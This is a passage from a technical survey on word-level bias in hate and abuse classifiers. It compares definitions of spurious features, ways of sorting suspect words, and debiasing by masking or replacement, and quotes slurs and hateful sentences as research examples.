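These papers mostly discuss reviews and sentence pairs, but their definitions can also be applied to words in abusive posts:

| Word | *Competency Problems* | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| a slur | spurious | legitimate, because replacing it can change the label | often necessary, and the closest of the three to sufficient |
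| "donkey" | spurious | legitimate, for the same reason | sometimes necessary, rarely sufficient |
| "muslim" | spurious | depends on the label and the replacement | necessary for hate speech, less so for abuse in general, sufficient for neither |

"Donkey" is the simplest case. Replacing it in "what a donkey you are" can remove the insult, but adding it to a post about a farm doesn't make the post abusive. Under the strict view, a classifier may not use the word, while under the other two it may, provided it also uses the rest of the sentence.

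Even a slur is not decisive evidence of abuse. For *Antisemitic Messages?*, Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023) searched a 10% sample of Twitter for four terms and drew tweets at random from the results. Two trained annotators labelled each tweet, discussed their disagreements and dropped the few tweets they couldn't agree on. Only 34% of the 283 tweets with a particular anti-Jewish slur were labelled antisemitic, and many of the others criticized people for using it. Of the tweets with a slur that combines "Zionist" with "Nazi", 88% were labelled antisemitic.

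*Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) describes 40,000 Reddit comments that all contain slurs, and 51% of the comments are derogatory. The comments come from deliberately chosen communities, so 51% isn't an estimate for Reddit as a whole. The 34% for the anti-Jewish slur describes tweets that people actually wrote with the slur, often to discuss it. It isn't the slur's probability of sufficiency, which concerns what would happen if someone added the slur to other harmless texts.

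Whether "muslim" is legitimate evidence depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. The sentence "Muslims disgust me" is both abusive and hate speech. With "Christians" instead, it is still hate speech. With "bankers" it is still abusive, but not hate speech under definitions that cover only protected groups, and with "cauliflower" it is neither. Naming a protected group therefore matters to the hate speech label, but it shouldn't matter which group it is. As a result, "muslim" will look spurious if it is only swapped for other protected groups, but necessary if any fitting word can replace it.

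*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests and sensitivity tests. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as replacing "Muslims" with "Christians". A sensitivity test makes a small change that should reverse the label, such as replacing "Muslims" with "cauliflower". A good hate speech classifier would pass both, but one that ignored all group names would fail the sensitivity test.

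In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) measured how six classifiers use such words. They started with openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims that a classifier had flagged. To estimate necessity, they replaced the group's name, sometimes along with other words, and checked how often the prediction changed. To estimate sufficiency, they kept the name, replaced other words and checked how often the prediction stayed the same. The replacements came from a language model trained on harmless posts, so they were unlikely to be hateful themselves.

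The table shows three of the classifiers. The last column gives the share of neutral or positive sentences about the group that each one flagged.

| Training data and label | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random tweets, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Mostly random tweets, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Reddit comments, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
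| Reddit comments, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Lexicon-based tweets, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Lexicon-based tweets, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

High necessity caused no obvious harm. The two words were almost equally necessary in the first classifier, but it flagged harmless sentences about Muslims far more often because "Muslims" was nearly enough by itself to trigger a flag. Three of the six classifiers have exactly the same pair of error rates, 2% and 78%, which is suspicious and makes the evidence somewhat weaker, but the pattern also holds for the other three.

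The classifier trained on abuse labels from the mostly random tweets relied least on the groups' names, so their necessity was low, but it made a different kind of error. It flagged 37% of the test sentences that attacked objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

### Predictive but unfair

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined the reasons 287 papers gave for calling a correlation spurious. Only 4% used a causal definition. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation wouldn't hold on new data. Papers also cited relevance (36%), possible harm (28%) and what a human would use (18%), and some gave several reasons.

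"Bias" is similarly ambiguous when researchers apply it to a word. They may mean that the word predicts abuse only in a particular dataset, that it wouldn't predict abuse where people use the classifier, or that relying on it is unfair. A word can be biased in one of these senses but not another, and word counts address only the first.

A word's correlation with abuse can be real even when a dataset exaggerates it. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. When Jikeli and colleagues sampled 4,605 tweets containing "Jews", only 10.5% were antisemitic. Even allowing for the different platforms and labels, the dataset greatly exaggerated the association. But there was still an association. If about 0.7% of all tweets are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues found, a tweet containing "Jews" is roughly fifteen times as likely to be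 hateful as the average tweet.

The share of sampled tweets with "Jews" that were antisemitic also varied over time. It was 19.6% between May and August 2021, a period that included a flare-up of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and 5.6% from September to December. A classifier trained on the summer's tweets would have given the word too much weight as a sign of antisemitism by autumn.

Even a correct estimate can be unfair to use. With these rough figures, a logistic regression with "Jews" as its only feature would give the word a weight of about 2.8. If a classifier added that weight for a post whose other words gave a 10% probability of hate, the estimate would rise to about 65%. A site that removes posts above 50% would delete a harmless post about Jews but keep a similar one about gardeners. People who write about Jewish life, many of them Jewish, would lose posts because other people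 attack Jews.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls this kind of reasoning compounding injustice. A talk summarized in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) gives an example from hiring. If society unjustly pressures women to do more childcare, and employers then prefer men because women take more parental leave, the employers add to the injustice. The statistic is accurate, but that doesn't justify using it against women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likewise distinguishes how well an algorithm does its task from whether it is fair.

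A classifier that ignores the word "Jews" might miss attacks on Jews, which would also be unfair to them. That is a good reason to let the word count in combination with others, as in "Jews disgust me", but it doesn't justify raising the abuse score of every post that mentions Jews.

Slurs raise the same problem when their targets reclaim them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge 300 posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement was very low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement is a difficulty for every view described above, because they all depend on each text having a correct label. If members of the targeted group disagree about whether a post is hateful, it is unclear whether replacing the slur would change the label.

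Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current AI systems on the same posts. Annotators had been asked to suppose that each post's author belonged to the group, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with these judgments, and one, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. The slur itself seems to have been enough to trigger WildGuard, though its developers designed it mainly to screen chatbot conversations, so this result is less representative of moderation on social media.

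### The exception for obviously hateful words

Badjatiya and colleagues proposed SOAC two years before *Competency Problems* appeared, but they start from nearly the same principle. They argue that a program that finds place names can treat "Pakistan" as strong evidence of a location, but hate speech detection has to combine words rather than depend on individual ones. The symmetric variant of their Pinned Bias metric follows this principle by pinning every word at 0.5.

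They then say that bias removal shouldn't affect "obvious hateful words", and suggest identifying these with a standard dictionary of abusive words. This exception makes sense only if some single words are good evidence of hate. In that case, the principle is too broad and SOAC needs a way to recognize those words, but its published steps don't include the dictionary check.

The exception would probably protect swear words that caused some of the errors the paper attributes to bias, because most dictionaries of abusive words would include them. Perspective scored "oh shit, i did that mistake again" at 0.91, and the researchers' classifier scored "that's just fucking great, man" at 0.80. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti also point out in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?* that people often swear casually on social media, sometimes with positive social effects.

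It would be more consistent to say that a word can count as evidence if changing it can change the correct label, but that it should rarely determine the label alone. "Shit" could then be legitimate evidence and still have too much weight. Badjatiya and colleagues' method doesn't allow for this, because it either replaces a word or leaves it unchanged.

The exception is still better than treating slurs the same way as "gotta". Restricting it to slurs would also deal with the two swearing examples. But the anti-Jewish slur that was antisemitic in only a third of the tweets Jikeli and colleagues studied would keep whatever weight it got from the training data.

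## How are bias-prone words separated from words that do signal abuse?

Badjatiya and colleagues suggest removing any word found in a dictionary of abusive words from the list of suspected biases, so that obviously hateful words aren't treated as biases. This method takes the least work. Sorting the list by hand takes more, and testing how a classifier responds to each word takes the most. All three methods rely on someone's judgment of what a word means, because word counts don't contain that information.

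### Removing the words in an abuse dictionary

When words are checked against a dictionary of abusive terms, the result depends almost entirely on the dictionary. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, combined nine well-known collections of abusive terms into one list of 21,263 entries. They dropped very short words, plurals and anything without a structured entry in Wiktionary, which left 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of these, more than a third, had a harmless meaning as well as an offensive one, including "swine", "tart" and "curry".

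*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes a similar problem with six popular dictionaries, whose entries were to be the starting point for finding new hateful words. Some entries were ordinary words that would have led the search to irrelevant ones. "India", for example, would have led to the names of other countries. Removing such words left 749.

A broad dictionary therefore exempts many words that should be checked for bias. The list of 2,989 abusive words mentioned earlier matched 77% of the harmless comments in one Wikipedia sample, so using it here would exempt a large part of everyday vocabulary.

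Any slur missing from a narrow or outdated dictionary stays on the list of suspected biases, and the developers may train their classifier to ignore it. Regional slurs are especially at risk. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, by Sayan Ghosh and colleagues, gives the example of "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists. Perspective gave a sentence containing the slur a toxicity score of 0.18, but 0.71 when "prostitutes in the press" replaced it. People also keep inventing slurs and giving old words new meanings, as they did with "snowflake". Hatebase had terms in 95 languages when *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) described it, but someone has to notice a new slur before adding it.

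A dictionary also exempts swear words from being treated as bias-prone, even when a classifier weighs them far too heavily. Adding "shit" before "that's just sad man" raised the probability of hate from 0.24 to 0.85 in Badjatiya and colleagues' classifier, and exempting the word would leave this error in place.

Reclaimed slurs get the same treatment. Whether a slur is hostile often depends on who is speaking to whom, which a list of words doesn't record.

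### Sorting the words by hand

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) divided a list of words that might trigger a classifier into three categories. They then examined each category in Founta and colleagues' mostly random tweets, merging the hateful and abusive tweets into one toxic class.

| Category | Examples | Correlation with "toxic" | Harmless tweets flagged |
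|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive mentions of minority groups | "gay", "female", "Muslim" | 0.04 | 10% |
| Possibly offensive mentions of minority groups | slurs, "queer" | 0.26 | 86% |
| Possibly offensive words unrelated to identity | swear words | 0.67 | 65% |

The last column gives the false positive rate of a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, measured on tweets containing a word from that category.

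The correlations are a poor measure of how offensive the words are. Slurs have a lower correlation than swear words mainly because they are rarer, occurring in about 4% of the tweets compared with about 25% for swear words. The classifier's scores imply that only about 14 of the 553 test tweets with a word from the middle category were harmless. The 86% therefore represents about 12 wrongly flagged tweets, too few to say much about reclaimed slurs.

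For inoffensive group names, the correlation is almost zero, yet the classifier flagged 10% of the harmless tweets that contained them, compared with roughly 5% of harmless tweets overall (inferred from its published scores). A category can therefore contain bias-prone words even when its average skew is almost zero.

These categories don't cover a word like "football", which is neither offensive nor the name of a group, so Ramponi and Tonelli added a fourth. They call a word's association with hate authentic if the word is likely to be useful evidence on any platform, and spurious if it shouldn't help predict hate.

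| | Related to a minority group | Not related to a minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs, including reclaimed ones | swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious | "muslim", "woman", "nigerian", "lgbt" | "people", "streets", "trump", "yeah" |

To find words to sort, they used posts from Reddit, Twitter, the lightly moderated network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets whose creators hadn't relied on keyword searches. The procedure had four steps:

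1. They split the posts into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the language model BERT works with.
2. For each platform, they calculated every token's PMI with the hateful class, set negative values to zero and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1.
3. They took a logarithm to make the scores less uneven and averaged them over the four platforms.
4. They kept the 200 tokens with the highest averages, all at least 0.33.

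The formula they print for the third step can't be quite what they used. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, so no token could have reached 0.33. They probably added 1 before taking the logarithm.

Averaging favors tokens that are skewed across datasets. "Jews" and "women" moved up, while "rt", the retweet marker, fell out of the top ten. This helps find biases that many classifiers share, but makes it harder to find the mistakes of a single dataset. "Football" was skewed because of how one team searched Twitter, so it would probably have had a low average and never reached the annotators.

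Two annotators with training in linguistics and language technology then judged whether each token was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority identity. For every token they saw five randomly chosen posts that contained it. Ramponi and Tonelli measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

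A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Their kappa was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their differences. If chance agreement was about 30%, which is plausible for these categories, they agreed on 78% of the tokens before the discussion and 88% after it, which would leave about 24 tokens in dispute. The higher kappa partly reflects one annotator persuading the other, so it is weaker evidence of whether two people working separately would sort the words the same way.

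Most of the disputed tokens were pieces of words, which can appear in both slurs and harmless words. For others, the annotators interpreted the term differently. Ramponi and Tonelli published both annotators' answers for these tokens instead of forcing a decision.

The annotators agreed that 122 of the 200 tokens were spurious, of which 40 were related to identity and 82 were not. So at least 61% of the tokens most strongly linked to hate, even across four platforms, were not good evidence of it. However, 33 of the 82 were pieces of words, such as the plural ending "-s", which a count of whole words would miss.

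Some of the agreed decisions are debatable. "Kill" is labeled authentic, but "murdered" is labeled spurious. The list of harmless identity terms includes "homo", perhaps because BERT splits "homophobia" into "homo" and a second piece. It also includes "queer", which Zhou and colleagues call possibly offensive, and "brown", which the automatic tool in *Power of Explanations* left out because the classifier wasn't very sensitive to it.

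The results also depend on who sorts the words. Ramponi and Tonelli's two annotators worked at the same Italian research institute, and the researchers acknowledge that their tokens reflect a Western context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to judge attacks on Black people more leniently and African-American English more harshly. Annotators who share such beliefs might agree closely with each other despite their bias.

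### Testing what each word does to the score

Sorting words by hand shows what people think of them, but not how a classifier treats them. Ghosh and colleagues examine the two separately, asking whether a word itself raises the toxicity score or merely occurs in toxic posts, and whether it should raise the score.

| | It should raise the score | It should not |
|---|---|---|
| It does | correct: "bastard" | bias: "hindus" |
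| It does not | missed abuse: "madarchod" | correct: "indian" |

"Madarchod" is a strong Hindi insult that Indians also use when writing in English. Perspective gave "Madarchod, let it go!" a score of 0.10, but 0.97 when the English equivalent replaced the Hindi word. A word in the top right cell needs less weight, and a word in the bottom left needs more. A method that only looks for words with too much weight would miss the words that need more.

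The study started from 73 million tweets that Perspective had scored, and used statistical tests to pick out the words typical of each country's toxic tweets. The lists ranged from 260 terms for Jamaica to 666 for India. The other countries were Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Mexico and the Philippines.

Ghosh and colleagues then put the nouns and names, about 77% of the terms, into the 33 template sentences described earlier. With the original word "person", the templates' scores ranged from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group terms whose 33 scores changed in similar ways. They tried three to six groups and chose four after inspecting the results.

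| Effect on the templates | Examples from India | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises scores, most of all in the middle of the range | "muslim", "feminist", "christian" | bias |
| Raises nearly all scores to a high level | "morons", "bastards" | insults that Perspective recognizes |
| Raises low scores but hardly changes high ones | "presstitute", "terrorist", "donkey" | insults that it recognizes only weakly |
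| Changes little | "journalist", "child", "congi" | harmless words and unrecognized slurs |

"Congi" is a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party. It appears alongside "child", which shows that the test can't distinguish a harmless word from a slur that the classifier never learned. "Indian" was also in the first group, so Perspective treated it less correctly than the table of the two questions suggests.

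The first group is not clearly a case of bias, because many templates with middling scores are hostile, such as "I really dislike person" and "These people are ruining our city". Putting "muslims" into these sentences turns general hostility into an attack on a religious group, so a higher score may be correct. A higher score after the same change to "I am going to the movies with a person" would be much clearer evidence of bias.

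To check the groups, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters per country, except in Jamaica, where they couldn't find any. Each rater labeled 60 words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown. Ten were control words, and the researchers excluded raters who got more than three wrong. For each country, the design provided five ratings for each of 250 words.

If the groups were right, raters would find words in the first and last groups about equally inoffensive, weakly recognized insults more offensive, and recognized insults the most offensive. The averages mostly followed this pattern. In India, the ratings for the first and last groups did not differ significantly.

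Nigeria was an exception, as raters there found the first group more offensive than the last, and even slightly more offensive than the weakly recognized insults. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that people inside a community can judge words differently from outsiders. The way the words were clustered may also explain the result. The first group for Nigeria contained "maggot" and "junkie" alongside "feminist" and "africans", while the group of weakly recognized insults contained "nigerians". Mixing insults and harmless words would bring the averages closer together even if Nigerians judged each word as everyone else does.

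The ratings support the groups overall, but don't show that any particular word is in the right group. The raters saw words without sentences, so they couldn't say when "donkey" is an insult. The researchers suspect that their Indian raters came disproportionately from the middle class, the upper castes and states with large technology industries. People from these backgrounds may not be the best judges of caste or religious slurs.

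### Correcting the words after sorting them

The different groups should need different corrections. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues trained their own classifier, since they couldn't retrain Perspective. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, and comments from the Civil Comments platform, and focused on 120 suspect words. They compared three corrections:

- deleting every training comment that contained one of the words
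- replacing the words with a marker for an unknown word
- training the classifier further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word

The table uses a version of AUC, which here is the probability that the classifier scores a toxic comment without the word higher than a harmless comment with it. This probability falls when the classifier puts too much weight on the word. The last three columns show how much each correction changed it.

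| Group | Before | Deletion | Replacement | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bias | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Recognized insults | 0.71 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Weakly recognized insults | 0.83 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Little effect | 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Deletion and replacement helped only with the recognized insults and gave slightly worse results for the words that most needed correcting. They also lowered the classifier's overall F1 from 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.63, respectively. Balancing kept F1 at 0.69 but barely helped with the likely biases.

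Ghosh and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT had already learned the biases from its pretraining text, before it was trained on any labelled comments. Deletion also removes the harmless comments that could have taught the classifier how people normally use the word.

The gains for insults may be legitimate, because the low starting value of 0.71 means that the classifier often overrated harmless comments containing an insult. As with "shit", a word can be real evidence of abuse and still carry too much weight, so putting it in the right category doesn't determine how much weight it should get.

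### Sorting with language models

Language models can do some of the sorting, though they have been inconsistent so far. They could be most useful for languages without a good dictionary.

Franzese and colleagues looked for English words that had become insults but kept an older, harmless meaning. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to classify whether the definitions of each of their 2,503 ambiguous words included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. They gave it the definitions without the words themselves, so that a word's reputation couldn't affect the result. The model identified both kinds of meaning for only 522 words, although Wiktionary's labels gave both to all 2,503. When the prompt included two worked examples and quotations, the count rose to 2,427. Franzese and colleagues rejected that version as too weak a filter, but it was much more accurate by Wiktionary's labels.

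Two larger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then classified each of the 522 words twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. A word qualified if the model labelled it hateful in only one role. The lists of qualifying words from any two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, and lists from different models by about 5%.

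The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and kept the 23 words that each model had found at least once. A manual check removed four, including "troll" and "yahoo". The final list included all five examples the researchers had chosen in advance, among them "karen" and "snowflake", but these are well-known cases and so provide little evidence of how many others the models missed. Repeated runs are advisable when using a model to sort a list of suspect words.

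Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, avoided having to put each word in a single category by building vocabularies of derogatory terms that explain each term's harmless meanings as well as its offensive ones. The Greek word "αδελφή", for example, means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for a gay man. They drew the terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Experts filtered the Greek terms by hand. Claude Sonnet 3.7 filtered the English and French ones, and two legal experts checked a tenth of the results and found over 90% satisfactory.

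When a listed term occurs in a post, a language model reads the post and the term's entry and decides which meaning applies. Of the English posts that Claude flagged this way, 94% were hateful according to a majority of annotators, but the method found only 29% of all the hateful English posts. Recall was about the same in French and Greek. Most hateful posts evidently contained no listed term or used one in a way the model judged harmless. Adding a second check, in which Claude looked for hate without a word list, raised English recall to 89%, while the second check alone reached 76%. The test set had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong on a real platform, where hate is rare.

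Models may also detect slurs that are too new for a dictionary. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), GPT-4 gave high hate scores to posts with coined anti-Muslim slurs, such as blends of "Muslim" with an insulting word, even though the researchers chose posts with little other abusive language.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. The eight systems that Chance and Chang tested had kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 with the majority judgment of community members. For the n-word, almost every system agreed with community members less often than expected by chance. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use in their instructions. Most of the models came out in 2024, so newer ones might do better.

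The added definitions didn't always help the systems tell reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. After its instructions allowed reclaimed language, Google's ShieldGemma gave violation scores that were lower by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts partly because it gave lower scores to slurs in general.

Work in other languages is also limited by scarce examples. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. Reclaimed uses were far rarer than other uses in the data. Speakers also reclaim slurs differently in each language, so a method that works in English may not transfer.

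### Which mistake costs more?

If developers mistake a word that signals abuse for a bias-prone one and reduce its weight, their classifier will miss more abuse. If they make the opposite mistake and leave a bias-prone word alone, the classifier will keep flagging harmless posts.

When Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to rely less on swear words, the share of harmless tweets with swear words that it flagged fell from 65% to 44%. But F1 for toxic tweets also fell, from 92.3 to 85.6, and the false positive rate for tweets with inoffensive group names rose from 10% to 14%. Some of the drop in F1 may not be real, because Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in the test tweets.

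Putting too many words on the list also has a drawback. In *Power of Explanations*, reducing a classifier's reliance on one word affected words with similar meanings as well. The paper therefore favors a short list, although the list could in principle include every neutral word.

A simple calculation shows when a word deserves to count heavily. Suppose a site flags every post containing a word, a share s of those posts is abusive, and missing an abusive post is k times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Flagging them all is better than flagging none if

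k > (1 − s) ÷ s

The tweets that Jikeli and colleagues labelled for antisemitism, described in the previous section, give realistic values for s:

| Word | Share antisemitic (s) | Flagging is better if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| "Jews" | 10.5% | 8.5 |
| an anti-Jewish slur | 34% | 1.9 |
| a slur combining "Zionist" and "Nazi" | 88% | 0.14 |

Real classifiers also use the other words in a post, so a site rarely has to choose between flagging every post that contains a word and flagging none. But the calculation shows why the share of abusive posts has to be measured on a sample of ordinary posts. In one of the skewed datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the posts mentioning "Jew" were abusive. At that rate, flagging every such post would seem worthwhile even if a missed abusive post were only a third as bad as a false alarm.

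## What happens when the listed words are deleted, masked or replaced?

Once developers have a list of bias-prone words, they can edit the training posts so that the classifier cannot learn from those words. Editing needs no new data and works with any type of classifier. Badjatiya and colleagues preferred it to adding more posts, because new posts bring in other words, which may themselves be skewed. However, editing removes any real information in the words along with the bias.

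### One sentence, seven versions

Suppose "muslim" is on the list and a training post reads "my neighbor is a muslim". The post could then become any of the following:

| Operation | Edited post |
|---|---|
| Deletion | my neighbor is a |
| Masking | my neighbor is a PLACEHOLDER |
| Part-of-speech tag | my neighbor is a NOUN |
| Entity tag | my neighbor is a RELIGIOUS-GROUP |
| Similar word | my neighbor is a christian |
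| Broader term | my neighbor is a person |
| Averaged embedding | my neighbor is a TAG |

Badjatiya and colleagues tested all of these methods except deletion and plain masking. A mask is a single reserved token that replaces every listed word. Entity tags only work for names, such as those of people, organizations and groups, so they leave "gotta" unchanged.

Two of the methods use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program calculates them from a large collection of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Each time a listed word occurs, the similar-word method picks at random from the original word and the words with the closest embeddings. "Muslim" might become "christian" in one post, "hindu" in another, and stay the same in a third. The averaged-embedding method instead replaces the word with a tag whose embedding is the average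 of the embeddings for the original word and a few similar words.

The broader terms come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "color" above "red", for example. The program searches upward from the listed word until it finds a term that occurs in the training posts. A setting from 0 to 5 determines how many levels above the listed word the search starts.

Developers also have to decide whether to edit new posts in the same way before the classifier scores them. If they leave the posts unedited, some will contain "muslim", a word the classifier was never trained on. If they edit the posts, the classifier will receive the placeholder or tag, which may have become skewed during training.

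### Results on tweets and Wikipedia comments

Badjatiya and colleagues measured bias with Pinned Bias, their metric based on one-word scores, and accuracy with ROC-AUC. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches against the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a post changes. The area under this curve is the AUC defined earlier, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

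The table shows their results for the words that SOAC found. Bias is the asymmetric variant of Pinned Bias, which counts only scores above 0.5.

| Replacement | Bias, tweets | ROC-AUC, tweets | Bias, Wikipedia | ROC-AUC, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.437 | 0.955 | 0.067 | 0.952 |
| entity tag | 0.454 | 0.961 | 0.042 | 0.959 |
| part-of-speech tag | 0.090 | 0.960 | 0.048 | 0.954 |
| similar word | 0.325 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0.936 |
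| WordNet, level 3 | 0.326 | 0.963 | 0.033 | 0.941 |
| averaged embedding | 0.000 | 0.958 | 0.054 | 0.953 |

Averaged embeddings removed all of the measured bias on tweets but only a fifth of it on Wikipedia comments, less than any other method in the table. The reason is unclear. Entity tags didn't help with the tweets because the list consisted of words like "lol" and "gotta", not names. WordNet lacks much of Twitter's slang, and starting the search at a higher level raised bias, from 0.291 at level 0 to 0.387 at level 5. The tweets have a small vocabulary, so the program often found no suitable broad term in it.

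Most of the differences in ROC-AUC are too small to matter. The unedited classifier's score shouldn't depend on the word list, yet on Wikipedia it was 0.957, 0.952 and 0.956 for the three lists, even though each figure is an average of ten runs. Only the similar-word method clearly lowered ROC-AUC on Wikipedia, to about 0.936 with all three lists.

ROC-AUC can also stay almost the same when false alarms for a single word change a lot. By the earlier estimate, harmless comments containing "gay" make up about 0.23% of all harmless Wikipedia comments. Even if a classifier ranked all of them above every toxic comment, its ROC-AUC would be only about 0.0023 lower than if it ranked them all below every toxic comment.

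### Does a bias score of zero mean that the classifier is fair?

On tweets, averaged embeddings also reduced the mean variant of Pinned Bias to 0.0000, which is only possible if all the listed words get the same score. That score is 0.0204 away from 0.5, because the symmetric variant was 0.0204, and it isn't above 0.5, because the asymmetric variant was zero. "Lol", "girl", "gotta" and the other listed words must therefore all score 0.48, compared with about 0.94 before the edit.

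The simplest explanation is that the classifier received the same tag for every listed word. Badjatiya and colleagues seem to have edited the test words as well as the training posts. They say part-of-speech tags left small differences on the hand-made list because the software tagged "gay" as an adjective rather than a noun, which could matter only if the classifier received the tag instead of the word. A zero would then show that the classifier received identical input for the listed words, not that it had learned to use them fairly.

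The score of 0.48 is surprisingly low. Every SOAC word occurs in more abusive tweets than neutral ones, so the tag that replaced these words should too. A logistic regression with the tag as its only feature would give it a score above 0.5. The lower score may reflect how the network handles a text consisting of a single tag more than how it treats the tag in a full tweet.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, show how equal treatment can still be bad treatment. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and masked 35 identity terms with one shared token, both in training and when scoring new text. The table gives the toxicity scores for five harmless sentences:

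| Sentence | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier wrongly flags only the sentence about gay people, while the masked one flags all four sentences with a masked term. "Christian" was not among the masked terms. The mask token alone scores 0.54, probably because it replaced words like "gay" and took on their skew.

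Before masking, swapping one listed identity term for another in a harmless comment changed the comment's score by 0.140 on average. Masking those terms reduced the change to exactly zero, as it must, since the classifier then received identical text. For terms that weren't on the list, the average change stayed almost the same, at 0.090 instead of 0.091. On real comments containing the masked terms, masking did help the classifier correctly pass more of the harmless ones, but the classifier also caught fewer of the toxic ones.

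Badjatiya and colleagues' examples are similarly mixed. With averaged embeddings, the score of "he is a gay" fell from 0.786 to 0.493, just below the threshold. The score of "Katrina is a female african who is sikh" fell from 0.782 to 0.535, so the classifier would still flag it. They present a fall from 0.928 to 0.294 for "are you a nerd?" as an improvement, although the question may well be an insult.

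### The template test set

Whole sentences test a classifier better than single words do. Dixon and colleagues built 77,000 sentences by inserting identity terms into templates, half of which are toxic. With "gay" inserted, a harmless template produces "I am a gay person, ask me anything", and a toxic one produces "gay people are gross and universally terrible". Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference in the classifier's performance between terms must come from the terms themselves.

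For each term, Dixon and colleagues calculated the pinned AUC described earlier. They then added up the differences from the overall AUC:

pinned AUC difference = the sum over all terms t of |AUC − pinned AUC of t|

A value of 0 means the classifier performs equally well for all terms. The balanced templates also avoid the weakness of pinned AUC that *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* describes.

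Badjatiya and colleagues used this test to compare their replacements with Dixon and colleagues' method, which adds neutral text from Wikipedia articles to the training data:

| Method | Pinned AUC difference | ROC-AUC on the templates |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.785 | 0.948 |
| similar word | 3.480 | 0.910 |
| entity tag | 2.893 | 0.945 |
| added neutral text | 1.699 | 0.957 |
| WordNet, level 2 | 1.634 | 0.958 |
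| part-of-speech tag | 1.053 | 0.958 |
| averaged embedding | 0.629 | 0.971 |

With about 50 terms, the average difference per term was 0.056 without correction, 0.034 with added text and 0.013 with averaged embeddings. The similar-word method made the bias worse, perhaps because it often replaced one identity term with another that was just as skewed.

These totals shouldn't be compared directly with the ones Dixon and colleagues published, 6.37 without any correction and 4.07 with added text, because those are probably sums over the ten classifiers they trained of each kind. Their corresponding total for false positive rates is 74.13, but the maximum for one classifier is 51, since each of the 51 terms can contribute at most 1. Dividing by ten would give a pinned AUC difference of about 0.64 per classifier before any correction, almost the same as Badjatiya and colleagues' best result.

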